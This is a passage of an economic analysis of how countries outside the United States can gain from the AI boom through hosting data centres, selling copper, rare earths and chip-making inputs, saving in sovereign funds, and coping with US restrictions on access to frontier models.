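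Short contracts pay the highest rents. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half of the $40 billion a year per gigawatt quoted by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, or $10 billion to just under $20 billion. A reasonable figure for a long-term host to use is therefore $12 billion a year per gigawatt.

The whole market for this electricity is also fairly small. If data centres use 1,000 TWh in 2030, they will buy about 515 TWh more than in 2025. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the additional sales would bring in $31 billion a year for all countries together, including the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend more than twenty times as much on capital projects this year.

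### How much stays in the host country

Suppose a foreign company earns $12 billion a year from a one-gigawatt site. It employs 500 people at $80,000 each, pays $6 million a year for land, and pays a 1% property tax on $14 billion of buildings and power equipment. Its local subsidiary runs the site, and the parent company covers the subsidiary's costs plus a fee of 8% of those costs. If the costs are $7 billion a year, mostly for chips that wear out or become obsolete, the subsidiary makes a profit of $560 million and pays $84 million in tax at 15%.

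| Payment | Host receives ($ million a year) | Extra income for the host ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 526 | 131 |
| Wages | 40 | 10 |
| Land | 6 | 3 |
| Property tax | 140 | 140 |
| Corporate tax | 84 | 84 |
| Total | 796 | 368 |

The last column subtracts what the host gives up. It assumes that the electricity costs $45 per megawatt-hour to produce, including a normal return for the power station's owners. It also assumes that the workers would otherwise have earned $60,000, and that the land would have earned half as much. The host receives 6.6% of the site's revenue, but its net gain is only 3.1% of revenue.

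These inputs are invented, and the result depends mostly on tax. If the company reported its full profit of $5 billion locally, the host's gain would rise to about $1 billion. If the host waived both taxes, its gain would fall to $144 million. If it also sold the electricity below cost, at $40, it would lose $31 million a year.

Some governments give up a lot of tax to attract data centres. India offers foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about ten times its yearly electricity bill at $60 per megawatt-hour. A host that forgoes tax on the site loses much of what it could have earned from hosting, though it may not lose much revenue from AI as a whole. In Wossnig's simulation of Britain, the location of the servers hardly changed tax revenue in the long run.

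Construction brings in more money for a while. If half of the $14 billion for buildings and power equipment went to local firms, and a fifth of that was extra income, the country would make a one-time gain of $1.4 billion. Most of the builders would have to find other work when construction ended.

A gain of $368 million a year would be about 0.7% of output for a country that produces $50 billion a year, but only about 0.01% for Britain.

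### What a host can charge for speed

A country that can connect a data centre quickly could charge much more than $60 a megawatt-hour. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million over its life, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. A company should therefore be willing to pay twice the American price for electricity if it can start a year sooner. For a one-gigawatt site, a year's delay would cost roughly $5.5 billion, about as much as ten years of electricity at $60.

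Anything the host charged above its own costs would be economic rent, but competition from other sites limits how much it can charge. In the same model, a site in the UAE is worth only 3.5% more than one in the United States, or about $3.5 billion per gigawatt. If the UAE asked for more than that, the company would do better to build in Texas. If American projects became nine months faster, the UAE's advantage would disappear.

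Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections rather than subsidise electricity. Chips make up most of a site's cost and have similar prices everywhere, so a subsidy has to be very large to change where a company builds.

### What happens to other people's electricity bills

A data centre can raise or lower the price that other customers pay for electricity. Suppose a grid costs $2 billion a year to run, however much electricity it carries, and sells 40 million megawatt-hours a year. That cost comes to $50 per megawatt-hour. If a one-gigawatt data centre that runs constantly can use the existing grid, sales rise to 48.76 million megawatt-hours and the cost per megawatt-hour falls to $41. If the data centre needs new lines and plants that cost another $1 billion a year, the cost per megawatt-hour rises to $61.50.

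The government can avoid this increase by charging the data centre for the new equipment. The extra $1 billion would be about 8% of the site's revenue in the example. The IEA says that data centres need not raise prices where there is spare supply, and that governments decide how to share the costs. Prices are more likely to rise where supply is already tight, because companies can build a data centre faster than a utility can build a power line.

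### The United Arab Emirates, Norway and Ireland

The UAE is trying to earn money as an investor as well as a host. G42, an Emirati technology group with close ties to the government, is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate one gigawatt of it, under the name Stargate UAE. A preliminary deal with the United States in May 2025 would have allowed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips into the country each year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres.

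The Emirati state can collect rent and dividends through companies it partly owns, and it charges large multinationals a 15% minimum tax. Officials set electricity prices, so if data centres raise the cost of power, state utilities may bear the increase before households notice.

In 2025, the industrial group Aker and the British company Nscale announced a 230-megawatt site near Narvik, Norway. They would own the site together and rent out its chips. That September, Microsoft agreed to pay about $6.2 billion over five years for computing capacity there, or $1.24 billion a year. Even if the site ran at full load and paid $30 per megawatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $60 million a year, or 5% of Microsoft's payments.

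Norway keeps an unusually large share of the profits from its electricity. Public bodies own about 90% of its hydropower, and larger plants pay a 45% tax on their economic rent on top of the ordinary 22% corporate tax. If a data centre pushes up the price of electricity by $10, about $6.70 of the increase goes to the government in tax, and public owners get most of the rest.

Norwegian households can still lose out. Electricity is cheap around Narvik partly because there aren't enough power lines to carry the surplus south. In 2024 it cost about half as much in the north as in the south-west. Large new buyers will use up some of that surplus and probably raise local prices. Since October 2025 the government has offered households a fixed price of about 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour before tax, which protects them from large increases but does little for those who already pay less.

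Ireland has had data centres on a large scale for longer. They used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. American companies own most of the big sites and use them to serve customers across Europe. Irish firms get no special right to the computing power. The grid operator has in effect stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin until 2028. Under rules from late 2025, new sites must provide enough generation or storage of their own to match their demand.

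Irish households pay some of the highest electricity prices in the EU. It is hard to know how much of this is due to data centres, because Ireland also burns a lot of imported gas and has a scattered population that is expensive to connect. Ireland's tax receipts also don't show whether hosting data centres has been worthwhile. The country collected about €28 billion in corporate tax in 2024, not counting back taxes from Apple, but much of it came from a few American companies that hold patents and book foreign sales in Ireland, which they could have done without putting servers there.

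### What hosting gives beyond income

A host country can ask for computing power as part of its payment. If it reserved 5% of a one-gigawatt site for its own hospitals, universities and public offices, that capacity would be worth $600 million a year at ordinary rental rates, more than the site's whole electricity bill. The company would probably want lower taxes or cheaper electricity in return. But when chips are scarce, a small country might find it hard to buy that many at any price. Having its own share would also let it run open-weight models without an AI company's permission.

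Hosting also gives a government some bargaining power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can inspect a local data centre, tax it, and require its owner to work with local firms. They compare a group of hosts to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and argue that the hosts could cause real harm by taking even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power offline.

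Comparing data centre hosts to oil exporters probably overstates the power of a single host, because most hosts don't own the chips the way exporters own their oil. AI data centres may draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, so a country with one gigawatt would have about 1% of the total. If it cut off the electricity, it would lose the income and scare away other investors, while the chips' owner would move its most important work elsewhere. The threat would be stronger if every other data centre were full.

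Having the servers nearby also does not guarantee access to the models that run on them. A model's owner can stop providing or updating it. Local servers can be attacked too. In March 2026 Iran struck two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long war would make a site in the UAE worth 7.8% less than one in the United States, instead of 3.5% more.

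### American control over chips and companies

The United States can limit what a host earns by withholding export licences for chips. The UAE waited months for the first licences after its 2025 deal. That November, the US government approved up to 35,000 advanced chips for G42, about a third of what the preliminary deal would have given it each year. Companies replace their chips every three to six years, so a host that needs licences has to get American approval each time.

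The United States can also restrict who uses the chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department limited remote access to advanced American chips, mainly to stop Chinese companies from training models on them. A host that had hoped to rent capacity to Chinese customers might now have to find others.

Four days later, President Trump said that American companies that built data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would otherwise take all the data centres. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump mentioned a planned site in Finland and said his administration would not allow it.

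Trump gave no rate or start date, and said he had not yet told his own officials. The US constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Inquisitr notes that Trump did not say whether he would ask for Congress's approval, and that the Democrats will have a majority there from January. So he may never introduce the tax. But companies that depend on the government for export licences and permits might still delay foreign projects.

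If the tax were set at 10% of the cost of a one-gigawatt site, it would add $4.1 billion. Each year's delay costs about $5.5 billion, so a company that would otherwise wait more than a year for electricity at home would still do better abroad. A 25% tax would add about $10 billion, and building abroad would then be worthwhile only if it saved almost two years. Hosts would have to lower their own charges to compete.

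The tax might not apply to American companies that rent from foreign owners, as Microsoft does in Narvik. Countries with rich investors, such as Norway and the UAE, could then build sites and lease them out. They would keep more of the profit but would also own chips that could lose much of their value within a few years.

### The risk of stranded power plants

A power plant can last for decades, but an AI company may need its electricity for only a few years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report, for example, that Anthropic and Google rent data centre capacity from SpaceX under deals they can cancel at 90 days' notice.

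Suppose a country borrows $3 billion at 6% interest to build a power plant and lines for a data centre, and repays the loan in equal instalments over 25 years. If the data centre closes after five years, the country still owes about $2.7 billion. It can sell the electricity to others, but perhaps at a much lower price. If the price fell from $60 to $30 per megawatt-hour, a plant producing 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year would bring in $263 million less each year.

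Nobody can be sure how much electricity AI will need. According to the IEA, the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but people keep finding new uses that need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple answer. Funding for AI could also run out. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 five large American companies' capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time, so they increasingly depend on lenders and outside investors.

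Many proposed data centres are never built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that developers drop two thirds of their requests for power when they have to pay for them. A government can therefore ask for a large deposit before it builds anything, and for a contract that makes the company keep paying for the power plant even if the company leaves. A company with several other sites to choose from might refuse, and the government would then have to decide whether to carry the risk itself.

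## What can a country earn from its minerals, factories and other physical inputs?

AI companies and their customers also need copper, rare metals, factories and chip-making machines, many of which are outside the United States. If AI makes mental work very cheap, these physical inputs could become the scarce part of production, and their owners could charge much more for them. A country's extra earnings from selling them count towards R in the rough sum for its net gain, as earnings from data centres do.

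### How a scarce input can take a growing share of income

Suppose the world produces everything with labour and one natural resource in fixed supply, whose owners initially receive 5% of all income. AI workers then make labour ten times as plentiful, and later a hundred times.

The resource's new share depends on how easily producers can use labour in its place. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the resource becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, producers use 0.5% less of it relative to labour when σ is 0.5, and 2% less when σ is 2. In a standard model of production, the shares follow this rule:

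resource's share ÷ labour's share = (5 ÷ 95) × g^((1 − σ) / σ)

Here g is the factor by which labour has grown. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1, so a tenfold increase in labour changes the ratio from 5:95 to 50:95. The resource's share is then 50 ÷ 145, or 34%.

| σ | Labour | Resource's share of income | World output | Resource owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 10 times | 34% | 7 times | 48 times |
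| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 100 times | 84% | 17 times | 282 times |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 10 times | 1.6% | 9 times | 3 times |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 100 times | 0.5% | 91 times | 10 times |

If the resource is hard to replace, extra labour is of little use without more of the resource, so output can never exceed twenty times its starting level, however much labour there is. If the resource is easy to replace, its share of income falls below 2%, but its owners' income still triples because plentiful labour makes each tonne more useful. The owners would gain nothing only if labour could replace the resource perfectly.

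No single metal starts with a share of world output near 5%. Mines produce 23 million tonnes of copper a year, worth about $320 billion, or 0.3% of world output, at $14,000 a tonne, roughly this summer's price. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour would raise copper's share to about 3%.

### Factories outside the United States

In the Forethought essay, Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are there. He gives the example of a German factory that builds robots with American AI. To use illustrative numbers, suppose the factory makes a profit of €10 million a year without AI and could make €50 million with it, before paying for the AI, which costs the seller €1 million a year to run. If only one company sells AI that good, it can charge almost €40 million, and the factory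 is hardly better off. If several companies compete, the fee falls towards €1 million and the factory keeps about €49 million.

The factory keeps that profit only while such factories are scarce. If hundreds of others start making the same robots, competition will push down the price, and most of the gain will go to the people who buy the robots. Existing factories will lose much of their scarcity value once robots can build new ones quickly. An ore deposit should keep its value for longer, because robots can't build another one.

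American companies might also buy such factories. If investors pay ten times annual profit, the German factory is worth €100 million before AI and €490 million after. An AI company knows earlier than anyone what its models can do, so it might buy the factory for €120 million while the owners still think that price is generous. If several well-informed buyers bid, the owners would get much closer to €490 million.

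Germany would keep some of the gain even if the factory were sold to a foreign owner. The workers would still be in Germany, and Germany could tax the factory's profit, although the owner could reduce that profit by charging the factory licence fees.

### Copper

Latin America produces around 40% of the world's mined copper, according to the IEA, and the Democratic Republic of Congo is the second-largest producer after Chile. China has 40% to 50% of the world's smelting capacity.

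S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) forecasts that data centres and their power equipment will use 2.5 million tonnes of copper a year by 2040, up from 1.1 million in 2025. World demand grows from 28 million to 42 million tonnes in the forecast, so AI and other computing account for only a tenth of the increase. Electric cars, renewable power and grids account for half. Several mining companies and Google supported the study, and miners benefit if investors and governments expect a shortage. The forecast for data centres also assumes that electricity supply won't limit their growth. In a more cautious case, they use 1.7 million tonnes.

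Data centre builders would probably pay much more for copper if they had to. A one-gigawatt site for training AI uses about 39,000 tonnes, which costs about $550 million at $14,000 a tonne. Doubling the copper price would therefore add only 1.3% to the site's $41 billion cost.

Copper producers gain from AI mainly because it raises the price of all the copper they sell. If every 1% of extra demand raises the price by 2%, the extra 1.4 million tonnes for data centres would raise it by almost 7%. Chile, which mines about 5.4 million tonnes a year, would earn an additional $5 billion, or roughly 1.5% of its national output. Part of that would leave the country because foreign companies own many of its largest mines, though Chile's government can take up to 46.5% of a large mine's operating profit in tax.

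Transformative AI could require far more copper than this forecast predicts, mainly for the factories, houses and power lines that a billion robots could build. The robots themselves would need much less. S&P Global estimates that a humanoid robot contains 4 to 8 kilograms of copper, so a billion would need at most 8 million tonnes, less than a third of one year's current demand.

The copper industry already shows how income moves to the scarce stage of production. Mines traditionally pay smelters a fee for turning ore concentrate into metal. China has built so many smelters that they now compete for too little concentrate. The IEA reports that the benchmark fee for 2026 is zero, the lowest ever agreed, and that smelters outside China run at less than 70% of capacity. The IEA also calculates that Latin America could raise the value of its mineral production by nearly 50%, to about $220 billion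 a year by 2035, if it refined much more of what it mines. But with fees this low, very little of the increase may be profit.

### Rare earths and gallium

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors, including those of robots. Gallium is used in some types of chips. *AI Governance and the Geopolitics of Extraction*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, puts China's share of rare-earth mining at 60–70%. The IEA estimates that China refines over 90% of the world's rare earths and over 90% of its gallium.

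AI needs only small amounts of gallium and rare earths. IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres' gallium demand in 2030 could reach 10% of today's supply. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* reports a figure of about 3% for rare earths from the same study. The rare-earth market is worth only a few billion dollars a year, so even a large price rise would add little to the income of a country as big as China.

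China has gained bargaining power instead. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, and some carmakers abroad had to pause production. In October it announced much wider controls, which would also have covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. The IEA estimates that the wider controls could have disrupted production worth $6.5 trillion a year outside China. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed a truce. China suspended the wider controls, and the United States halved a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

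China is extending the truce for short periods at a time. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the wider controls are suspended until 10 January 2027. The licences introduced in April 2025 are still compulsory, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium to the United States until 27 January, though sales to military users remain banned (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

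The controls have given other countries a strong reason to find new suppliers. Gallium and two heavy rare earths recently cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. New refineries outside China cost around 50% more to run on average, and only one company outside China supplies the equipment for one important step in making magnets. But the IEA estimates that building alternative supply chains for magnet rare earths would take about $60 billion over ten years, one-twelfth of what four American technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone. China's share of rare-earth refining has already fallen slightly because of new production in the United States and Malaysia.

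### What Congo and Indonesia gained from export bans

Congo produces about three quarters of the world's cobalt, a metal used in many batteries, and has tried to raise the price by selling less. It banned exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October. The quota for 2026 is 96,600 tonnes (Ncube, 2026, *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper*). According to the IEA, the price rose around 130% between January 2025 and April 2026, largely because of these limits. That month, Africa Intelligence's *Kinshasa on verge of winning its bet on the cobalt market* (2026) reported that the president's office expected large tax receipts.

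But Congo sold far less cobalt. Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) puts exports in the first half of 2026 at 41,100 tonnes, 59% below the same period of 2024. If the price was 2.3 times as high and the volume 41% as large, revenue was about 6% lower. Congo still had the cobalt it held back, so it could come out ahead by selling it later at a good price.

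By the autumn that looked less likely. The price had begun to fall, and on 30 November Congo banned exports again, with no end date. Voltgrid News' *Congo Cobalt Export Suspension Starts Nov. 30; AP Cites 75% of Supply* (2026) reports that the regulator blamed weaker consumption and growing stocks. Battery makers can also avoid cobalt by using lithium iron phosphate batteries, which have spread quickly.

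In 2020 Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore to make companies that wanted the ore build smelters in the country. Its exports of nickel products rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to over $30 billion in 2022, and it is now the world's largest nickel refiner. But Chinese companies control about three quarters of the refining capacity, and Indonesia gave many smelters long tax holidays. The new smelters also produced so much nickel that the world price fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2025. Indonesia gained jobs and an industry, but its gain in income was much smaller than the rise in exports.

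In June 2026 Congo also banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates, to make companies process them in the country (Reuters' *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says* (2026)). Indonesia's success with nickel will be hard for Congo to repeat with copper, because Congo mines only about 15% of the world's copper, while Indonesia mined about 30% of the world's nickel when its ban began. There are also already too many copper smelters.

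### Chip machines and memory

Companies essential to the chip supply chain earn far more from AI than most mineral producers do. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips, and it made a net profit of €9.6 billion in 2025. Congo's entire cobalt quota for 2026 would sell for a little over $5 billion at about $55,000 a tonne, before costs.

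AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, and nearly all of it comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. SK Hynix made an operating profit of about 47 trillion won in 2025, almost half of its revenue and equal to 1.8% of South Korea's national output.

These profits don't automatically reach the public, because foreign investors own roughly half of both South Korean companies. This year the South Korean president's policy chief suggested an "AI dividend", which would give citizens part of the gains from AI and chips. An opinion article in The National, an Emirati newspaper, says the idea caused a fierce debate and argues that the real issue is who owns the companies. A quarter of SK Hynix's 2025 profit, shared equally among all South Koreans, would be about 230,000 won (roughly $150) each. But in 2023 the company made an operating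 loss of nearly 8 trillion won because memory prices had collapsed. A permanent dividend would therefore need savings from good years.

In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advises rich countries other than the United States and China to build their strategy around such bottlenecks, which include the chip machinery, robotics, industrial data and factories needed to turn cheap intelligence into useful products. He advises them not to compete in building frontier models, and to buy only enough compute to run essential services at home. He also warns against relying on office services that AI could replace.

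Leicht thinks this would give these countries political influence as well as income. If AI made every factory three times as productive, an ally whose factories had added 40 units of output to the American side would add 120. If the United States were only slightly ahead of China, it might therefore trade access to its best models for the use of German or Japanese industry. Leicht advises these countries to negotiate early, because he expects the terms to get worse as AI grows. AI could also help the United States expand its own factories. Leicht acknowledges that many people in the AI industry expect this to remove the allies' advantage, but he doubts it will, partly because of comparative advantage.

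### How long can an input stay scarce?

ASML's position rests on decades of accumulated knowledge, and AI is making knowledge easier to acquire. A copper deposit earns less than ASML today, but research can't create another deposit. If AI can do most engineering research, a rival might reproduce ASML's machines in a few years. The rival would still have to build and test them and find suppliers for the many precise parts, so ASML's advantage would probably shrink gradually.

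Minerals face competition from substitutes, new mines and recycling. S&P Global thinks that companies have already made most of the practical substitutions for copper. In data centres, it expects optical fibre to replace copper only in the cables between racks, which would save 4 or 5 of the 30 to 40 tonnes of copper used per megawatt. AI could discover new materials that replace more copper than S&P Global expects. The IEA expects recycling of the main energy minerals to rise from about 10% to almost 20% by 2040.

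New copper mines take 17 years on average from discovery to production. AI can help geologists find deposits, and investors are putting more money into the idea, but permits, environmental reviews and talks with local people take up much of that time. Based on current projects, the IEA expects supply to fall 25% short of demand in 2035, compared with 30% in last year's forecast. In the example with σ at 0.5 and ten times as much labour, doubling the supply of the resource would cut its share of income from 34% to 21%, and the price per tonne would be 17 times its original level instead of 48 times.

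Gallium is a by-product of aluminium and zinc production, so its supply responds slowly when its price rises. But the quantities are small, so other governments can fund new plants or a stockpile fairly cheaply. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost countries other than the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year.

Better mining technology can reduce a country's income from its mines. The price of a metal has to cover the costs of the most expensive mine that customers need. Suppose that mine's costs are $10,000 a tonne and a good Chilean mine's costs are $5,000. The Chilean mine earns the difference, $5,000 a tonne, as rent. If AI cuts every mine's costs by 40%, the price falls to $6,000 and the Chilean mine's costs fall to $3,000, so its rent falls to $3,000. If demand then grew so much that customers needed poorer deposits costing $10,000 even with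 AI, the rent would rise to $7,000. Mineral exporters therefore need AI to increase demand for metals faster than it improves mining. They also compete with one another, which was one reason commodity exporters did badly in the OECD model when they adopted no AI.

### Pressure from stronger buyers

A country that owns a scarce resource may still be unable to refuse a powerful customer. The World Bank's World Development Report for 2026 concludes that raw materials and data are rarely enough to balance developing countries' dependence on the main AI powers. It finds that the countries that have signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, tend to rely on the United States for defence and as an export market, while the United States depends much less on them.

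The Netherlands is rich and controls one of the most important machines in the world, but it has also yielded to American pressure. Since 2019, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and it later restricted some older ones. ASML lost sales as a result. The United States has leverage over ASML because the company makes essential light sources in California.

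Sellers do better when powerful buyers compete. Reuters' *Congo copper exports hit record levels as sales to US and Europe* (2026) reports that the share of Congo's copper going to the United States and Europe doubled in the first half of 2026, as the government tried to rely less on China, though Chinese companies still dominate the country's mines. The UN trade agency, UNCTAD, counts 58 partnerships on critical minerals since 2022 and nearly 100 new export measures since 2020. The partnerships give exporters more potential customers, but those customers can also buy from more suppliers.

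### The resource curse

In 1995 Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries whose economies depended heavily on exporting natural resources in 1971 had grown more slowly than others over the next two decades. Economists call this pattern the resource curse. Critics replied that a country can depend on resources because its other industries are already doing badly, so the slow growth may have other causes. Norway, Botswana and Chile have done well with oil, diamonds and copper, while Venezuela and Congo have not, which suggests that much depends on how a country is governed.

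A resource boom can hurt a country's other exporters by strengthening its currency. Suppose a Chilean winery sells a bottle abroad for $10 and spends 8,000 pesos making it. At 1,000 pesos to the dollar, it makes a profit of 2,000 pesos. If an AI boom raises the price of copper and brings in foreign money, the dollar might fall to 800 pesos. The winery would then make no profit, although its wine and workers are as good as before. If many exporters close, Chile will have fewer industries left when copper becomes cheap again.

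Mineral prices also swing widely, so governments tend to spend too much in good years and make painful cuts in bad ones. Large mining profits can encourage corruption and violence over who controls the mines. *Critical minerals and the new development dilemma* (2025), by the Bretton Woods Project, a British group that monitors the World Bank, warns that countries may go on exporting raw materials and importing manufactured goods unless they deliberately build other industries. It suggests starting with firms that solve local mining problems, such as working at high altitude.

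AI could make that advice easier to follow by giving new firms cheap expertise, or harder by helping their foreign rivals too. It also makes failure harder to recover from. A country that lost its other exporters during a copper boom might once have rebuilt its economy around call centres or simple office work, but AI may have taken over that work by the time the boom ends.

### Turning temporary income into shares in AI companies

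A country can protect itself by saving its mineral income in a sovereign fund, an investment fund owned by the state. Suppose a country earns an extra $2 billion a year from minerals for 15 years. If it spends the money as it comes in, it has nothing left when the boom ends. If it saves all of it and earns 5% a year after inflation, it ends up with about $43 billion. It can then spend 3% of the fund each year, or $1.3 billion, for as long as the fund earns at least 3% a year after inflation. Investing the fund abroad also keeps the money from pushing up the country's exchange rate.

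Norway has put its oil income into an investment fund since 1996. The fund is worth more than $2 trillion, or over $350,000 for each resident, and the government aims to spend about 3% of it a year on average. Most of the money is in shares in thousands of companies around the world, including around 1.3% of Nvidia. In June, Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion, so a stake of that size would have been worth about $65 billion, or more than $11,000 for each Norwegian. The fund has similar percentage stakes in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. If AI moves a large part of the world's income to these companies, Norway will receive some of it without taxing them or selling them anything.

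Shares in companies that profit from AI are useful mainly as insurance. Their price already reflects the profits that investors expect, so a country that buys now will do unusually well only if AI turns out to be more profitable than investors expect. The country's own exporters might also suffer most in that case, so the shares would pay out when it needed the money. If the AI boom collapses, the shares will lose value, but the country's call centres and software firms may keep their customers.

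Most countries can't afford much of this insurance. To replace $1 billion a year of lost exports by spending 3% of a fund each year, a country would need about $33 billion of shares. Norway could manage that easily, but for a country that produces $50 billion a year, it would be two thirds of annual output. A poor country might get more from spending the money on electricity and schools. Borrowing at 9% to buy shares that might return 5% would be reckless. Larger developing countries could start smaller, for instance by moving some of their public pension savings from domestic bonds to a world share index.

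A small shareholder also has little control. Owning 1.3% of a company would not let Norway stop it from withdrawing a service. Some of the most important AI developers may not have listed shares. OpenAI was still private in June, so a fund limited to listed companies could own it only indirectly, for example through Microsoft. The leader's government could also tax foreign shareholders more heavily, as the US Congress considered doing in 2025, or freeze their assets, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. A fund that owns shares in Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese chip companies as well as American ones would be less exposed to any one government.

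## What if foreign buyers are refused the best models?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The company said in a statement that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026).

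A country whose buyers are refused a model loses the value they would have gained from it beyond its price, as well as any tax on its sales. The country can still benefit from discoveries that others make with the model.

### How access can fail

The June ban was short. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that after two weeks the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to Bove (2026). But a later ban might affect only foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A company with such checks could obey an order like June's without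 cutting off Americans.

China may restrict exports too. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes draft controls from October on 23 AI technologies. They would cover deploying restricted models overseas. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and the draft exempts technology that is already public.

A company can also sell a model only to customers it chooses. When Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos in April, it said the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to over 40 other organisations, so they could secure their systems. OpenAI released a similar model, GPT-5.5-cyber, in much the same way. After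 the June order, some early users of Mythos, including the American company Cisco, kept the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

Some models never go on sale. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

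Finally, foreigners may get a model later than Americans, as happened when Mythos returned to American firms first. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July, days after the controls ended, the US government was still deciding which NATO allies could use models like Mythos. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects staggered access to become normal. US security agencies would get a new model first, then trusted American firms and perhaps a few foreign ones, and everyone else months later.

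Leicht also expects a shortage of computing power to limit foreign access. Serving one more customer costs a seller of ordinary software almost nothing, but each additional heavy user of AI needs chips that could serve somebody else. If chips are short, foreign customers may have to outbid American ones, or the US government may give Americans first claim. Some American politicians have already proposed a similar rule for the chips themselves.

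### When a few months matter

Suppose a country always gets new models six months late. If the best model becomes 10% more useful each year, the country's model is about 5% less useful than the best one. If the best model becomes four times as useful each year, the country's model is only half as useful.

The lag also matters more for some uses than for others. A hospital that uses AI to write discharge letters and check prescriptions can manage with an older model, because its work doesn't get harder when a hospital abroad buys a newer one. It would still be worse off if the newer model spotted tumours that the old one missed.

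A bank defending its computers is in a different position. Suppose American banks get a new model in January, and in July anyone can download one equally good at finding flaws. The American banks have six months to find and repair their flaws. If a bank in Manila gets the model only in September, it spends two months facing attackers with better AI than its own. It benefits from some of the American repairs, since Microsoft fixes Windows for all its customers, but nobody in America will check the Manila bank's own payment software.

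A lag in access to the best models can hurt companies when the best product takes most of the market, as *Against Comparative Advantage* argues. If two software firms bid for the same contract, the one with a slightly better model may win all of it. If two chemical companies find the same compound three months apart, the patent may go to the first.

In the 80,000 Hours interview with Reed, Leicht said a research lead of a few months may matter little while a new product takes two years to reach the market. If AI and robots cut that time to a few weeks, the company with the newer model could test and improve a product several times before its rival had started. Leicht thought a lag would do limited economic harm in the near term, and worried more that countries would lose the power to resist American demands.

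### Running an open-weight model instead

A country that loses access to the best American models can use open-weight models, which trail them by about four to eight months. Nobody can withdraw a model that the country has already downloaded.

In the earlier demand example, a slightly worse rival stops a single American supplier from charging more than 25. A ban then leaves buyers no worse off, because they switch to a model that is worth 15 less and pay 15 less for it. If several American companies compete and charge 10, a ban on sales by all of them cuts buyers' surplus from 4,050 to 2,812.5, or by almost a third. The older model might be worth far less to the bank in Manila than the example assumes.

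The country also needs enough chips. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs a server with several of the most advanced chips. Suppose such a server costs $500,000 and generates 5,000 tokens a second, or 432 million a day. If a million office workers each get 10,000 tokens a day from a chatbot, the country needs about 23 servers, costing $12 million. If they each use agents that generate a million tokens a day, it needs about 2,300 servers, costing almost $1.2 billion. A government that waited for a ban before ordering servers might find none for sale, and the United States could restrict chips as well as models.

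Poorer countries have more basic problems. *An Open Door*, a paper from the US think tank CSIS, notes that only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access. It suggests adapting small open models to local languages and needs, which can take less than a fifth of the energy needed to run a large model.

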